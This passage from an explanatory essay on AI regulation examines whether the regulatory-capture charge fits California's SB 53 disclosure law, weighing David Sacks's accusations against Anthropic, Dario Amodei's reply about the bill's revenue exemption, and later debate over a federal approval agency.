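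### The same charge against disclosure laws

Critics have used the ladder argument against laws that require no permission. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose essay had prompted Sacks's post, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

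A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller frontier developers still have a few light duties. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. At the time of the statement, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold, so it had backed duties that would apply to it but not to most new rivals.

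Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. This part of the reply is less convincing, because those customers build products on Claude, whereas Calder wants to sell a competing model. A company could value its start-up customers highly and still prefer not to compete with a start-up like Calder. Its customers might even pay more if Calder never entered the market.

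Most of the ladder argument fails for SB 53, because the law doesn't require developers to get permission. The leading companies also did not ask for the law as a group. The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly backed it, and cited reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats. OpenAI was large enough to comply easily, so if the law had offered it real protection from new rivals, its opposition would be hard to explain.

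Sacks has a better case when he complains of a "frenzy" of state laws. Even inexpensive duties can add up if a small company must track a different version in every state, though the frontier laws passed so far are mostly similar. Ng's warning about burdensome reporting also applies to a disclosure law that is expensive to comply with and has no exemptions.

By August 2026 Amodei's company, which had backed a disclosure law, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases. Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval. That objection applies directly to an agency that can hold up a release, but it would make little sense against SB 53, which doesn't make developers wait for approval.
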